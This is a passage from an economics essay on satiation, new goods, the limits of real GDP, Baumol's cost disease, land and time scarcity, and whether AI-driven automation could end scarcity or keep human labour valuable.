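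Funk also argued that the two sources of growth lead inventors in different directions. Cheap research tends to spread progress efficiently over different goods and technologies. He thought insatiable needs typically produce the "wrong kind" of growth, because the main insatiable needs are relative ones, the class that Keynes had set aside. If everyone in a country had enough food and heating but always wanted a more impressive car than the neighbours had, inventors could make money only from impressive cars. Measured output would rise every year, but each new model would please its buyer and displease the neighbours.

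How well this describes real growth depends on whether relative needs are the main insatiable ones. If people also want ever longer and healthier lives, insatiable needs would steer some research towards medicine, and few people would call that the wrong kind of research.

Satiation can also misdirect research. In *Satiation and Underdevelopment* (1996), Funk imagines two continents that differ only in that one has a head start. While they are isolated, both develop along the same path. Once the leading continent discovers the other and they begin to trade, inventors everywhere find it most profitable to improve high-quality products, because wealthy customers already have enough basic goods and want better ones. Skilled workers make these products. Raising productivity in basic goods is unprofitable, and landless, unskilled workers on the poorer continent cannot afford the education that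 would get them into the growing industries. They stay poor even though output per head grows indefinitely, and even if the population is constant.

In this model, the poor lack basic goods partly because the rich have had enough of them. It has been a poor forecast. The share of the world's population in extreme poverty fell from more than a third in 1990 to about a tenth, and many of the people who escaped it did so by making goods for richer countries. But the model still gives a reason not to take satiation among the wealthy as a sign that scarcity is ending for everyone.

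### New goods in the models

Saint-Paul extended his model by letting inventors add new goods. In this version, people can have enough of any one good, but they always enjoy greater variety. He found that a planner who cared only about consumers' satisfaction would never let the economy settle at satiation.

To illustrate Saint-Paul's reasoning, suppose people are satiated in a hundred goods and the planner cuts the supply of each by 2 percent. Marginal utility is zero at the satiation point, so people hardly notice. Under the utility function he assumes, they lose only 0.04 percent of the satisfaction they get from each good, which adds up to 4 percent of the satisfaction from one good. The cuts free enough resources to supply two more goods. If developing a new good takes half of these resources and producing it takes the other half, people gain the full satisfaction from one more good,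 25 times what they lost.

A market may fail to do this. Prices in the model reflect production costs, so a coat that takes twice as much work as a shirt costs twice as much, even when nobody has any use for another of either. At those prices, an inventor may decide that a new good would be unprofitable, even though the resources she would use have no other value to anyone. The economy can then stay satiated and stop inventing. It seems less likely to get stuck this way outside the model, where a firm whose customers had money they had no use for would presumably charge them more than the going price.

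Expectations can also decide the outcome. If people expect interesting new goods, they save to buy them later, which lowers interest rates and makes the research that produces those goods cheaper. If they expect nothing new, they save less and fewer new goods appear. When Saint-Paul allows technology to improve and people to choose their hours, the same economy can become a "consumption society" with steady hours and fast growth, or a "leisure society" in which growth is slower, hours fall towards zero and people approach satiation. He suggests that Americans and Europeans may have diverged in this way. Europeans do work less, but they are far from having all the goods they want, so taxes, unions and holidays still seem better explanations.

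There is firmer evidence that new goods can revive demand in existing markets. Moneta and Chai found that household spending on many categories of goods stopped rising above some level of income. Spending on leisure services followed this pattern in 1968, but later it kept rising with income, plausibly because firms had given people more ways to spend their leisure time.

Paul Romer made variety central to growth theory in 1990. In his model, researchers invent new kinds of machine, each invention makes the next one easier, and growth never has to stop. Other economists applied the same mathematics to consumer goods. In a simple version, a household's satisfaction depends on the index

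*C* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

where *c*₁ is the quantity of the first good, *c*₂ of the second, and so on up to *n* goods. If every good costs £1 and the household divides *E* pounds equally among them, *C* equals *n* × *E*. Twice as many goods do as much for the household as twice as much money. Its satisfaction could rise eightfold without the economy producing a single extra kilogram of anything.

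This version counts variety as more consumption, so it can't show whether new goods keep people wanting money. Showing that requires a limit on the satisfaction each good can provide. *When GDP Misleads* (2026), by the Stanford economists Philip Trammell and Chad Jones, adds up the satisfaction from every good that exists and assumes that no single good can provide more than a fixed amount. One of its examples is the banker Nathan Rothschild, who had enormous wealth when he died of an infection in 1836. He couldn't buy a cure because nobody had invented one.

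Suppose a quantity *c* of any good gives *c*/(1 + *c*) units of satisfaction, which can approach 1 but never reach it. A household with £9 to spend divides it equally among the goods available, at £1 a unit:

| Goods available | Satisfaction | Highest possible satisfaction | Value of an extra pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 4.50 | 9 | 0.25 |

With nine goods the household is five times as satisfied as with one, yet an extra pound is worth 25 times as much to it. The new goods have made it better off and given it more reason to want money. If the number of goods grows as fast as income, the household keeps buying the same amount of each, and an extra pound never loses value.

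Economists who study only existing goods can therefore mistake a limit on those goods for a limit on wants. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society named after the Golden Horde, a successor to Genghis Khan's empire, whose only consumer good is the horse, an example he developed in an interview with the research group Epoch AI. People there can ride horses, drink their milk and use their skins, so five horses are better than one. But each additional horse adds less, and no number of them would provide the life of a middle-class American today. The Horde's economists could measure satisfaction at every level of wealth, correctly find that it was approaching a limit, and still not know what people would want once someone invented the bicycle.

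### Why real GDP does not measure satisfaction

Growth models usually plot real GDP, which is not a reliable measure of how fully a country has met its wants. As the example of light showed, price indexes can miss the benefit of a better lamp. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that even perfect price data would not solve the problem.

Statisticians calculate the growth of real consumption by weighting the growth of each good by its share of spending:

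growth of real consumption = sum of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

The result tracks satisfaction only if everyone has the same tastes and divides spending among goods in the same proportions at every income. The second condition fails because people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, a pattern known as Engel's law.

Trammell imagines a country that produces only food, and its output grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances eventually grows by 1 percent a year. People are better off, because they have music as well as all the food they would have had without it. But as food becomes plentiful, they spend a larger share of their money on music. When they spend half on each, real consumption grows by 3 percent a year, and as the share spent on music rises further, growth falls towards 1 percent.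 If growth averages 2 percent a year over a century, real consumption rises about sevenfold, whereas without music it would have risen 131-fold. By the official measure, the country without quartets ends up 18 times as rich, although its people have the same amount of food and no music.

Real GDP can also depend on what a country produced in the past. If the musicians eventually stop playing, the country has exactly the goods it would have had if nobody had invented quartets, but its measured GDP is lower. Trammell told Epoch AI that for this reason "real GDP is not a quantity."

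His argument implies that a good that becomes free adds nothing to growth, however much of it people use, because it has no share of spending. Anyone with a computer can get unlimited copies of the *Canterbury Tales* for free, for example, and readers spend their money on new books instead. If one good after another stopped being scarce, growth would reflect only the goods that were still scarce.

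Trammell accepts that people generally live better in countries with a higher real GDP, and that decades of growth have generally improved lives. He claims only that real GDP is a poor way to compare possible futures, and that we should often prefer the one in which it grows more slowly. "Often" is hard to defend, because he doesn't try to estimate how likely different paths of technology are. But his examples show that explosive GDP growth doesn't necessarily mean people are close to having all they want, or slow growth that they are far from it.

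### Spending on longer lives

People who have little use for more goods may still want more time in which to enjoy the ones they have. Robert Hall and Chad Jones, whose full first name is Charles, built a theory of health spending on this in 2007. Suppose a person enjoys *u*(*c*) each year, so that another year of life adds *u*(*c*) to her lifetime satisfaction. An extra unit of consumption in a single year adds *u*′(*c*). A year of life is therefore worth

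*u*(*c*) / *u*′(*c*)

units of consumption. As she gets richer, she has more to lose by dying, and the goods she would give up to stay alive matter less to her.

The size of the change depends on how fast marginal utility falls. Suppose a year of life is at first worth one year's consumption. After consumption grows eightfold, a year of life is worth about three years' consumption at the new level to someone whose satisfaction is 1 + ln *c*, and fifteen years' to someone whose satisfaction is 2 − 1/*c*. (The added constants make a year of life worth having at the start and don't affect marginal utility.) Someone satiated with ordinary goods would give up all her surplus goods for another week of life.

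Hall and Jones used this to explain why Americans spent about 5 percent of national income on health in 1950 and 15 percent in 2000. They estimated that the best share would probably exceed 30 percent by the middle of this century. The share is now about 18 percent. Insurance, an ageing population and the rising relative price of medical care also increase health spending, so rising incomes are not the only possible cause.

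In their theory, people are harder to satiate with output as a whole than with consumer goods. If a country can turn steel and electricity into hospitals, vaccines and cancer research, another unit of output is still worth having when everyone has enough cars. The marginal utility of output would reach zero only if nobody wanted anything more that output could buy, including a longer life.

New goods complicate the prediction because they can also make consumption more valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023) quotes the abstract of a paper in which Trammell argues that models without new products overstate how far growth will lead people to give up consumption for other things. He told Epoch AI that medicine has so far behaved like a luxury, although its share of spending had recently fallen slightly in the United States and elsewhere. If inventors created delightful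 enough products, people might become less willing to give up consumption for safety.

Trammell and Jones used the theory in reverse to estimate how satisfaction has changed. Economists can measure what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death, for instance from the extra wages that dangerous jobs offer, and use this to put a monetary value on a life. Multiplying that value by the marginal utility of consumption gives lifetime satisfaction. Nobody can observe marginal utility directly, but in theory it falls each year by the interest rate minus the rate at which people discount the future. Trammell and Jones assume a discount rate of 1 percent.

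By their main estimates, the lifetime satisfaction of Americans has risen five- to sevenfold since 1940. Calculating satisfaction from consumption growth, using a standard function with a fixed upper limit, gives only a doubling. They think new and better goods are a natural explanation for the difference. Yet in the version that yields the sevenfold rise, all of the increase came before 1980, and satisfaction has fallen by about a fifth since then. That is hard to believe, because the mobile phone and much better treatment for heart disease arrived in that period.

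Taken literally, the same calculation implies that the marginal utility of spending, or the value of an extra dollar of consumption in constant prices, was about the same in 2024 as in 1940, despite the growth in between. If satisfaction rose with the logarithm of consumption, and consumption had grown by 2 percent a year, marginal utility would have fallen by about four fifths. But the estimate depends heavily on the 1940s, when inflation was far above the rate of interest. If the calculation starts in 1950, marginal utility falls by about a third. And if the interest rate that Trammell and Jones used was one percentage point too low, marginal utility has fallen by more than half since 1940.

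## Why have some things become dearer while most goods became cheaper?

Real GDP averages over prices that have moved in opposite directions. After adjusting for general inflation, a new car in the United States cost half as much in 2016 as in 1950, and home appliances cost about a seventh as much. Over the same years, health care more than tripled in price, and higher education became nearly six times as expensive. Helland and Tabarrok (2019), in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, see a clue to the cause in cars, which became cheaper to buy but 75 percent more expensive to repair.

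Much of the rise in the prices of schooling and medicine comes from progress in other industries, and for the most part neither has become scarcer.

### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol worked out the explanation in the 1960s, partly in a study of theatres and orchestras that he wrote with William Bowen.

Suppose the workers in an economy either make lamps or teach the piano. A worker can make four lamps or give four lessons a day, so a lesson costs the same as a lamp. A new machine then doubles the number of lamps each worker can make, and factories compete for workers until a day's pay buys eight lamps. Teachers still give four lessons a day, but they would leave for the factories if they earned half as much, so their pay also has to rise to eight lamps a day, and a lesson now costs two lamps.

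A lesson still takes a quarter of a day's work, but a lamp now takes only an eighth instead of a quarter, so the price of a lesson has doubled from one lamp to two. If everyone stays in the same job, the country has 400 lamps and the same 200 lessons. If ten workers move from the factory to teaching, it has 320 lamps and 240 lessons, which is more of both than it had before lamps became easier to make.

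Helland and Tabarrok apply the same reasoning to a Beethoven string quartet first performed in 1826. Four players needed 40 minutes to perform it then and still do, which adds up to about 2.7 hours of labour. The average production worker's real wage rose from $1.14 an hour in 1826 to $26.44 in 2010, so at that wage the labour for one performance rose in cost from about $3 to $70. They call quartets "costlier but not less affordable", because a country that could pay for them in 1826 can now pay for at least as many and still have far more of everything else.

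That is true of a country but not of every family in it. The price of a lesson follows average pay, so if the average doubles and a hospital porter's pay stays the same, he has to work twice as long to pay for one. The typical American family's income has grown much more slowly than productivity since 1966, and many parents who complain about fees are probably right that fees have become harder for them to afford.

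The industries where productivity grows slowly are mostly services. But some services, such as telephone calls and air travel, became cheaper because they depend more on equipment than on people's time. Huckleberries are goods, but they are hard to cultivate, so someone still has to walk through the woods and pick them. Productivity is hardest to raise when the customer is paying for a person's time and attention, as in a massage or a doctor's visit.

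### Does the explanation fit the record?

If Baumol was right, prices should rise fastest in industries where productivity lags, and overall productivity growth should slow as those industries take a larger share of the economy. Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, found both patterns in American industries between 1948 and 2001. He also found that output in the lagging industries fell relative to output elsewhere, though people could still have been getting more of these services every year, as the pupils did in the piano example.

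Helland and Tabarrok studied the rising cost of education and health care. American state schools spent $2,311 per pupil in 1950 and $12,673 in 2013, both in 2015 dollars. Seventeen-year-olds' mathematics scores varied by about 3 percent between 1978 and 2012, so better teaching can't explain the extra spending. Helland and Tabarrok also rejected administrative bloat as an explanation and, for medicine, the cost of malpractice claims. Their main explanation is that teachers, nurses and doctors, like other skilled workers, earn much more than they used to. A smaller part of the increase comes from schools and hospitals employing more of them. Between 1950 and 2010 productivity in manufacturing rose sixfold relative to productivity in health, education and government services, which is close to the rise in the relative price of education.

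The productivity of schools and hospitals is hard to measure, however. Statisticians have often estimated the output of public services from what governments spend on them, which makes productivity look flat even when it changes. The test scores provide independent evidence for schools. Medical productivity is more uncertain, because a heart patient in 2016 received far better treatment than one in 1950. The price of a given improvement in health may have risen much less than the price of a day in hospital.

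Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High* accepts these facts but blames governments for making the effect much larger. Public money increases the demand for teachers and doctors, which raises their pay and therefore the price of what they do. This must be true to some degree. But Helland and Tabarrok report that vets' real incomes doubled, just as dentists' and pharmacists' did, and pet owners mostly pay vets' bills themselves. (The comparison isn't clean, because a student who can become a vet can often become a doctor instead, so vets' pay may rise when governments spend more on doctors.)

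More Americans went to college as it became more expensive, which supports the claim that the country could afford it. At public universities, students' bills grew faster than the cost of teaching them because taxpayers covered a smaller share. Students paid about half of that cost in 2000 and nearly three quarters in 2015.

### When one slow input limits the rest

In the piano example the country could have more of both goods, but it could not have unlimited amounts of both. Suppose people always want equal numbers of lamps and lessons, and lamp-making keeps improving:

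| Lamps a worker can make in a day | Price of a lesson, in lamps | Workers who teach | Lamps and lessons produced, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 50 | 200 |
| 8 | 2 | 67 | 267 |
| 16 | 4 | 80 | 320 |
| 32 | 8 | 89 | 356 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 100 | 400 |

The first doubling of productivity in lamp-making raises output by a third, the second by a fifth, and the third by a ninth. Even if lamps took no labour at all, the country could only double its original output, because everyone would already be teaching.

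The same thing can happen inside a firm or a laboratory. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Economists call a step like this decision a weak link. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones notes that a modern desk computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

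How much a weak link matters depends on how easily other inputs can take its place. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, firms use about *σ* percent more of it relative to the other. Let *X* and *Z* be the quantities of two inputs and *Y* the output, all starting at 1, and let *s* be the share of costs that goes on *X*. A standard formula for output is

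*Y*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) = *s* × *X*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *s*) × *Z*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)

It is simplest when *σ* is one half, because the exponents are then −1:

1/*Y* = *s*/*X* + (1 − *s*)/*Z*

Suppose *X* accounts for a third of costs and *Z* never changes. Doubling *X* raises output from 1 to 1.2, and multiplying it by ten raises output to 1.43. If *X* becomes unlimited, its term disappears and output reaches 1.5, where it stays. For any *σ* below 1, making *X* unlimited multiplies output by

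(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1−*σ*))

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives this result and uses 0.3 as its main value for *σ*. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so at that value unlimited software would raise output by about 1 percent. Jones and Tonetti put the thinking work that people could do remotely at a computer at a third of GDP. Unlimited amounts of that work would raise output by 19 percent (the paper gives 18 percent).

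These gains are surprisingly small, partly because the formula keeps the other input fixed. It leaves the people who used to do the thinking work with nothing to do, whereas in the piano example the lamp makers became teachers. If the workers and equipment that automation released could all move to the remaining tasks and were as productive there, *Z* would rise by half:

| *σ* | Gain if nobody moves | Gain if everyone moves |
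|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14 percent | 72 percent |
| 0.3 | 19 percent | 78 percent |
| 0.5 | 50 percent | 125 percent |
| 0.75 | 238 percent | 406 percent |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The truth would probably lie between the two columns, since some accountants would make poor electricians. Output has a limit in both columns as long as *σ* is below 1, but that limit depends heavily on the value of *σ*. Jones and Tonetti support a low *σ* with the share of total income that businesses pay for the use of computers, which fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent although computers became vastly more powerful. If *σ* were above 1, the share should have risen. It did rise in the late 1990s, perhaps because firms were finding new tasks for computers.

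Automating more tasks removes bottlenecks. In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that the remaining bottlenecks might hold growth back even when machines do most tasks, but that growth could become explosive if AI automated all of production and research. Jones and Tonetti built a model in which automation and research speed each other up. In their model, if machines improve as they have in American business since 1950, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than if growth never accelerated. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

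Infinite income is a sign that the model has left something out, such as land or energy. The historical half of the study also rests on a weak measurement, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each decade. Based on those answers, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. If the true rate of automation was half as fast, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that the forecasts are too low and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. They disagree mostly about how soon machines will do the remaining tasks, and people's time will stay scarce as long as any essential task still needs them.

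### Land

The supply of land beside a particular railway station is fixed, unlike the supply of piano lessons, which a country can increase by training more teachers. Suppose a town has 1,000 equally good plots and 1,000 families, each earning £30,000 a year and spending a fifth of it, £6,000, on renting a plot. If everyone's income rises eightfold and the families still spend a fifth of it on rent, they will bid against one another until each plot rents for £48,000, and each family will have the same amount of land as before.

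The higher rent is scarcity rent, income owners receive because the supply can't grow with demand. Owners gain what tenants pay, so the town as a whole doesn't lose. But tenants can lose if incomes grow unevenly. Suppose half the families become twelve times richer and the other half four times. Total income still rises eightfold, and so does the rent per square metre. With a fifth of their income, the families who became four times richer can now rent only half as much land as before.

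*No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017) compiles house prices for 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012. Between 1950 and 2012, real house prices rose 3.3-fold, while construction costs rose only 1.5-fold. Few countries have long records of land prices, so the paper estimates them from the difference between house prices and construction costs. Assuming that land makes up half the value of a house, it finds that land prices rose 7.5-fold and accounted for 84 percent of the rise in house prices. Other plausible assumptions about land's share of a house's value put land's contribution to the rise between 76 and 92 percent.

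The rise in land prices seems to fit the growth in total income well. Income per head in most of these countries grew by 2 to 2.5 percent a year after the war, or about fourfold over the period. Their populations typically grew by around half, so the total income available to bid for land rose roughly sixfold, a little less than the price of land.

But measuring from 1950 makes the long-run rise in land prices look larger, because prices were then still below their 1913 level. Real land prices hardly changed between 1870 and the First World War, although incomes and populations were growing, and then fell heavily between the wars. According to Knoll and colleagues, they did not return to their 1913 level until the 1970s, and they have about doubled since 1980. Over the whole century, land became only two or three times as expensive, while income per head alone rose much more. If the supply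 of well-placed land had been fixed and people had kept spending the same share of income on it, its price should have risen far more.

Better transport is a likely reason why land prices did not follow incomes earlier. Someone who walks to work at 5 kilometres an hour and will travel for half an hour can live anywhere within 2.5 kilometres, an area of about 20 square kilometres. A tram that averages 15 kilometres an hour gives her nine times that area, and a car at 30 gives her 36 times. Railways, trams and cars could therefore bring land within reach of work much faster than populations grew. Once most families had a car and the roads were full, transport could add little more land, which may be why prices began to follow incomes. War damage, rent controls and changes in farming also affected prices between 1914 and 1950.

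#### Natural limits and building rules

The supply of housing can grow even where the supply of land is fixed, because builders can put ten flats on a plot that used to hold one house if the law allows it. Knoll and her colleagues' method can't distinguish a shortage of land from a shortage of permits, because it attributes to land any part of a house's price that construction costs don't explain. A field with planning permission may sell for many times the price of the field next to it, and the difference appears in their figures as dearer land.

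Comparing the price of a flat with the cost of adding another floor can help show whether a lack of land or restrictions on building make housing dear. An extra storey uses no more ground, so builders should keep adding storeys until a new flat sells for about what it costs to build. If flats sell for £300,000 and another floor would cost £150,000 a flat, something other than a lack of land is stopping the builders. In 2005, Edward Glaeser, Joseph Gyourko and Raven Saks found that flats in Manhattan sold for more than twice what they cost to supply, and they blamed restrictions on building.

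Geography also affects housing prices. Albert Saiz used satellite data to measure how much of the land around American cities is under water or too steep to build on. He reported in 2010 that cities with little usable land had more expensive housing and tended to have stricter building rules. Perhaps owners defend their views more fiercely where land is scarce. Because scarce land and strict rules tend to occur together, their effects are hard to separate, and nobody has worked out how much each has contributed to the worldwide rise in land prices.

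If rules are the main cause of the scarcity of housing, much of that scarcity is a political choice that voters could reverse without new technology. Towers on the seafront could give thousands of people a view of the water, but they would not make quiet houses on empty beaches less scarce.

### Time and attention

People also need time to enjoy what they buy, and productivity growth doesn't lengthen the day. Gary Becker of Columbia University, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, built this into the theory of consumption in 1965. He argued that people do not want goods as such. They combine goods with their own time to produce what they do want, such as a meal or an evening out. The full price of an activity is therefore

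full price = price of the goods + hours it takes × hourly wage

Suppose a concert ticket costs £40 and the evening takes three hours. For a woman who could earn £20 an hour instead, the full price is £100, including £60 in lost earnings. If her wage rises eightfold and the ticket still costs £40, the full price is £520, with £480 of it in lost earnings, and a free ticket would reduce that full price by only 8 percent.

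In *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970), the Swedish economist Staffan Linder argued that economic growth makes people feel more rushed. In his account, as people's working hours become more productive, they try to get more out of their free hours too, mainly by using more goods in each hour. They choose expensive pastimes over slow ones and do several things at once. He described a man who, after dinner, drinks coffee and cognac, smokes a cigar, reads a newspaper and listens to a Bach concerto while trying to entertain his wife. Possessions also take up time, because their owners have to choose, clean and repair them.

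A family with eight times as many goods as its great-grandparents and about the same amount of leisure has eight times as many goods for each hour of leisure. But many goods need no attention. Heating, a better mattress and a safer car improve hours that people would spend anyway. Washing machines reduce the time spent on housework, and medicine lengthens lives.

Daniel Hamermesh and Jungmin Lee tested the idea in a 2007 paper subtitled "Time Crunch or Yuppie Kvetch?" They used surveys from Australia, Germany, South Korea and the United States that asked people how often they felt short of time. Adults in higher-earning households reported more time stress than others who spent the same number of hours on paid work and housework. Becker's theory predicts this, because a richer household can afford more things to do but has no more hours to do them in. However, the survey answers can't rule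 out that well-paid jobs are more demanding, or that people who always feel hurried tend to earn more.

Information is an extreme case, because copying it costs almost nothing but reading it takes as long as ever. Herbert Simon argued in 1971 that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." On this reasoning, most of the cost of a newspaper is the value of the reader's time.

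Someone who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute gets through 30,000 words a day. That is a fairly long novel every three days, or about 6,000 novels in fifty years, and cheaper printing won't raise the number. Simon thought a computer could help only if it took in more information than it gave out. A program can save its user's attention by reducing a hundred reports to one page, but it uses up attention if it writes a hundred more.

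Shortage of time can also reduce people's wants for other things. Forethought gives the example of films that a person would mildly enjoy but would pay not to watch, because they have better uses for the evening. The same person might turn down a free boat, a free holiday cottage and most free concerts. Their demand for goods could then level off, much as Heilbroner expected, while they would give more than ever for another free afternoon.

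## Would scarcity remain if machines could make almost everything?

Free time, well-located land and some services have stayed scarce while machines made most goods cheaper. But machines have so far needed people at some stage in making nearly everything. Some technology executives expect machines to stop needing people soon, and think scarcity will then end. The economists who have answered them expect something to stay scarce, but disagree about what, and about who will earn the income from it.

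### The abundance view

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told an investment forum in November 2025 that "work will be optional" in perhaps ten or twenty years, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades*. He compared having a job to growing vegetables, which some people do even though buying them is easier.

At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, he predicted that robots would outnumber people and "saturate human needs," as Euronews (2026) quoted him. A transcript from the Forum omits the word "needs" but includes his explanation that people would eventually be unable to "even think of something to ask the robot for."

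By June, Elon Musk was predicting that money "will stop being relevant" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant' in the future*). He reasoned that robots would make the supply of goods and services grow faster than the supply of money, so prices would fall until nobody needed currency. In September he was still promising an "age of abundance" (Fore, 2026, *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*).

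Work could become optional without scarcity ending. A retired dentist with a good pension doesn't have to work, but she still pays for her groceries and can't afford everything she would like. The prediction that money will become irrelevant goes much further, and falling prices alone would not make it come true. If every price fell by 90 percent, a dollar would buy ten times as much, but people would still need prices to determine who got the flat overlooking the park. Musk's prediction therefore depends on satiation. He expects people to reach Heilbroner's ceiling and want nothing that robots can't supply.

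He himself expects a serious shortage of electricity in the near future. At Davos he called electrical power the limiting factor for AI, because chip production was growing exponentially while electricity supply outside China was growing by at most 4 percent a year. He expects solar power, eventually collected in space, to remove that limit.

The Daily Economy's *No, AI Won’t Make Money Obsolete* argues that abundance shifts scarcity to other things, such as land, people's time, electricity at peak hours, fast delivery and insurance against risk. If nobody charged for these, people would have to ration them by queues or official orders. This is a good argument for keeping money, but it doesn't show how much the remaining scarcity would matter, since people with all the food, housing and medical care they wanted might not mind queueing for a concert.

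Most people would also need an income from something other than work. Musk proposes a "universal high income." Rogelberg reports that Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies basic income, worries that the people who gain from AI will object to paying for everyone else.

### Would people pay for other people?

Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, thinks that human work could stay scarce and valuable even if machines could do all of it. In his account, automation makes commodities cheap, which raises real incomes. As people get richer, they spend a growing share of their money on human-intrinsic goods, which buyers value partly because a person provides them. He calls the people who provide these goods the "relational sector." A machine can't replace these workers without destroying part of what the customer is paying for, so their services become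 relatively expensive.

His main example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and then decided this had been a mistake. It hired more baristas per shop and credited handwritten notes, ceramic cups and comfortable seats with persuading customers to stay. One company's change of mind is weak evidence, and comfortable seats are not a human-intrinsic good, but customers clearly wanted more than coffee.

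Past evidence supports much of the argument. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri found that rising income explains most of the movement of jobs between sectors, and Hubmer found that richer households buy more labour-intensive goods and services. Neither result shows that buyers value human involvement for its own sake, since someone may hire a cleaner only because no machine can clean the house.

Imas and Graelin Mandel tested that desire in an experiment in which people bid for art prints. They told some bidders that a person had made the print and others that AI had been involved, and they varied how many copies existed. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of human-made art but only 21 percent to the value of AI-made art. Imas concludes that AI involvement makes an object seem reproducible, however few copies exist.

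He described the result differently in a June 2026 discussion with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that bidders paid much less for a human-made print when there were 500 copies, but that the number of copies didn't affect what they paid for the AI version. The two descriptions conflict, unless the 21 percent was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In both, exclusivity added more value to the human-made print than to the AI one.

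The experiment's results for art prints may not apply to the rest of the relational sector, in which Imas includes teachers, nurses and therapists. A collector may want a print because nobody else has it, but patients usually want a nurse for other reasons, perhaps her warmth or her judgment. The experiment did not measure how much they would pay for either.

Experiments on the value of human authorship have given mixed results. Columbia Business School reports that people rated identical works of art as more skilful and more valuable when the label said a person had made them. In Abel and Johnson's *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, 654 people read part of a short story labelled as human or AI writing. They rated the AI-labelled version lower, but were willing to pay as much money and do as much work to read the rest. If that is typical, surveys of what people admire overstate how much extra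 they will pay for a human author.

Automation has made recorded music abundant, but it has not made listeners' attention any less scarce. The streaming service Deezer receives tens of thousands of fully AI-generated tracks a day. Playing 10,000 three-minute tracks back to back would take about three weeks. AI tracks account for only a small share of Deezer's streams.

The small audience for AI tracks is only weak evidence that listeners prefer human musicians. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which must reduce how often people hear them. New uploads also compete with decades of popular recordings, and most new songs by people attract few listeners too. A fairer test would be to recommend new human and AI songs equally often and count how many people played each one to the end.

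### How a mild preference could keep wages high

Philip Trammell doubts that human-intrinsic goods will support wages in the long run, but his March 2026 Forethought essay first gives the best case that they could. Standard models of automation predict that the labour share falls towards zero once machines can do everything people can. Trammell shows that even a mild taste for human-intrinsic goods can reverse this prediction.

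Let *K* be the quantity of machine-made goods per person and *L* the quantity of human-intrinsic goods. A person's satisfaction is

*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

Machine-made goods can give her up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human-intrinsic goods can never give her more than 1. She could live very well without anyone else's work. An extra unit of machine-made goods adds 10e^(−*K*) to her satisfaction, and an extra unit of human-intrinsic goods adds e^(−*L*). Competitive prices are proportional to these amounts, because otherwise buyers would gain by switching from one kind of good to the other. Spending on each kind is its price multiplied by its quantity, so

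labour share = *L*e^(−*L*) / (*L*e^(−*L*) + 10*K*e^(−*K*))

This assumes that all the money spent on machine-made goods goes to the owners of machines and all the money spent on human-intrinsic goods goes to workers. The supply of human work per person can't grow much, so let *L* stay at 1 while machines multiply:

| Machine-made goods, *K* | Value of one more unit | Spending on machine-made goods | Spending on human-intrinsic goods | Labour share |
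|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9 percent |
| 2 | 1.35 | 2.71 | 0.37 | 12 percent |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52 percent |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99 percent |

When *K* doubles from 5 to 10, the value of one more machine-made good falls by over 99 percent, so total spending on such goods falls sharply. In the last row, the person spends 99 percent of her money on human-intrinsic goods, which provide about 6 percent of her satisfaction. She values machine-made goods far more as a whole, but she has so many that another one is worth almost nothing to her.

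Human-intrinsic goods are also a luxury in this model. Suppose *K* is 5 and almost everyone has the same budget. Someone with less than 38 percent of that budget would buy no human-intrinsic goods. A very rich person would spend around five sixths of each extra pound on them. This matches Imas's observation that the rich buy more human service.

The result depends on the list of machine-made goods staying fixed. Trammell thinks the list will keep growing, and he gives several other reasons to expect labour's share of income to fall.

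#### New machine-made goods

Variety models show how new goods can keep extra spending worthwhile, and the same reasoning applies here. Suppose inventors add more machine-made goods, each able to give as much satisfaction as the first. People have ten units in total and divide them equally among the goods available:

| Kinds of machine-made good | Units of each | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99 percent |
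| 2 | 5 | 35 percent |
| 5 | 2 | 3 percent |
| 10 | 1 | 1 percent |

With ten kinds of goods, nobody is close to having enough of any of them, so people again spend nearly all their money on what machines make.

Trammell uses Coca-Cola as an analogy. If 7Up were the only other soft drink, and its makers produced more and more of it while the supply of Coke stayed fixed, buyers would tire of 7Up and Coke's share of spending would rise. In fact, rival firms invented hundreds of other drinks. The original Coke had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, even though the company can restrict its supply to whatever quantity is most profitable.

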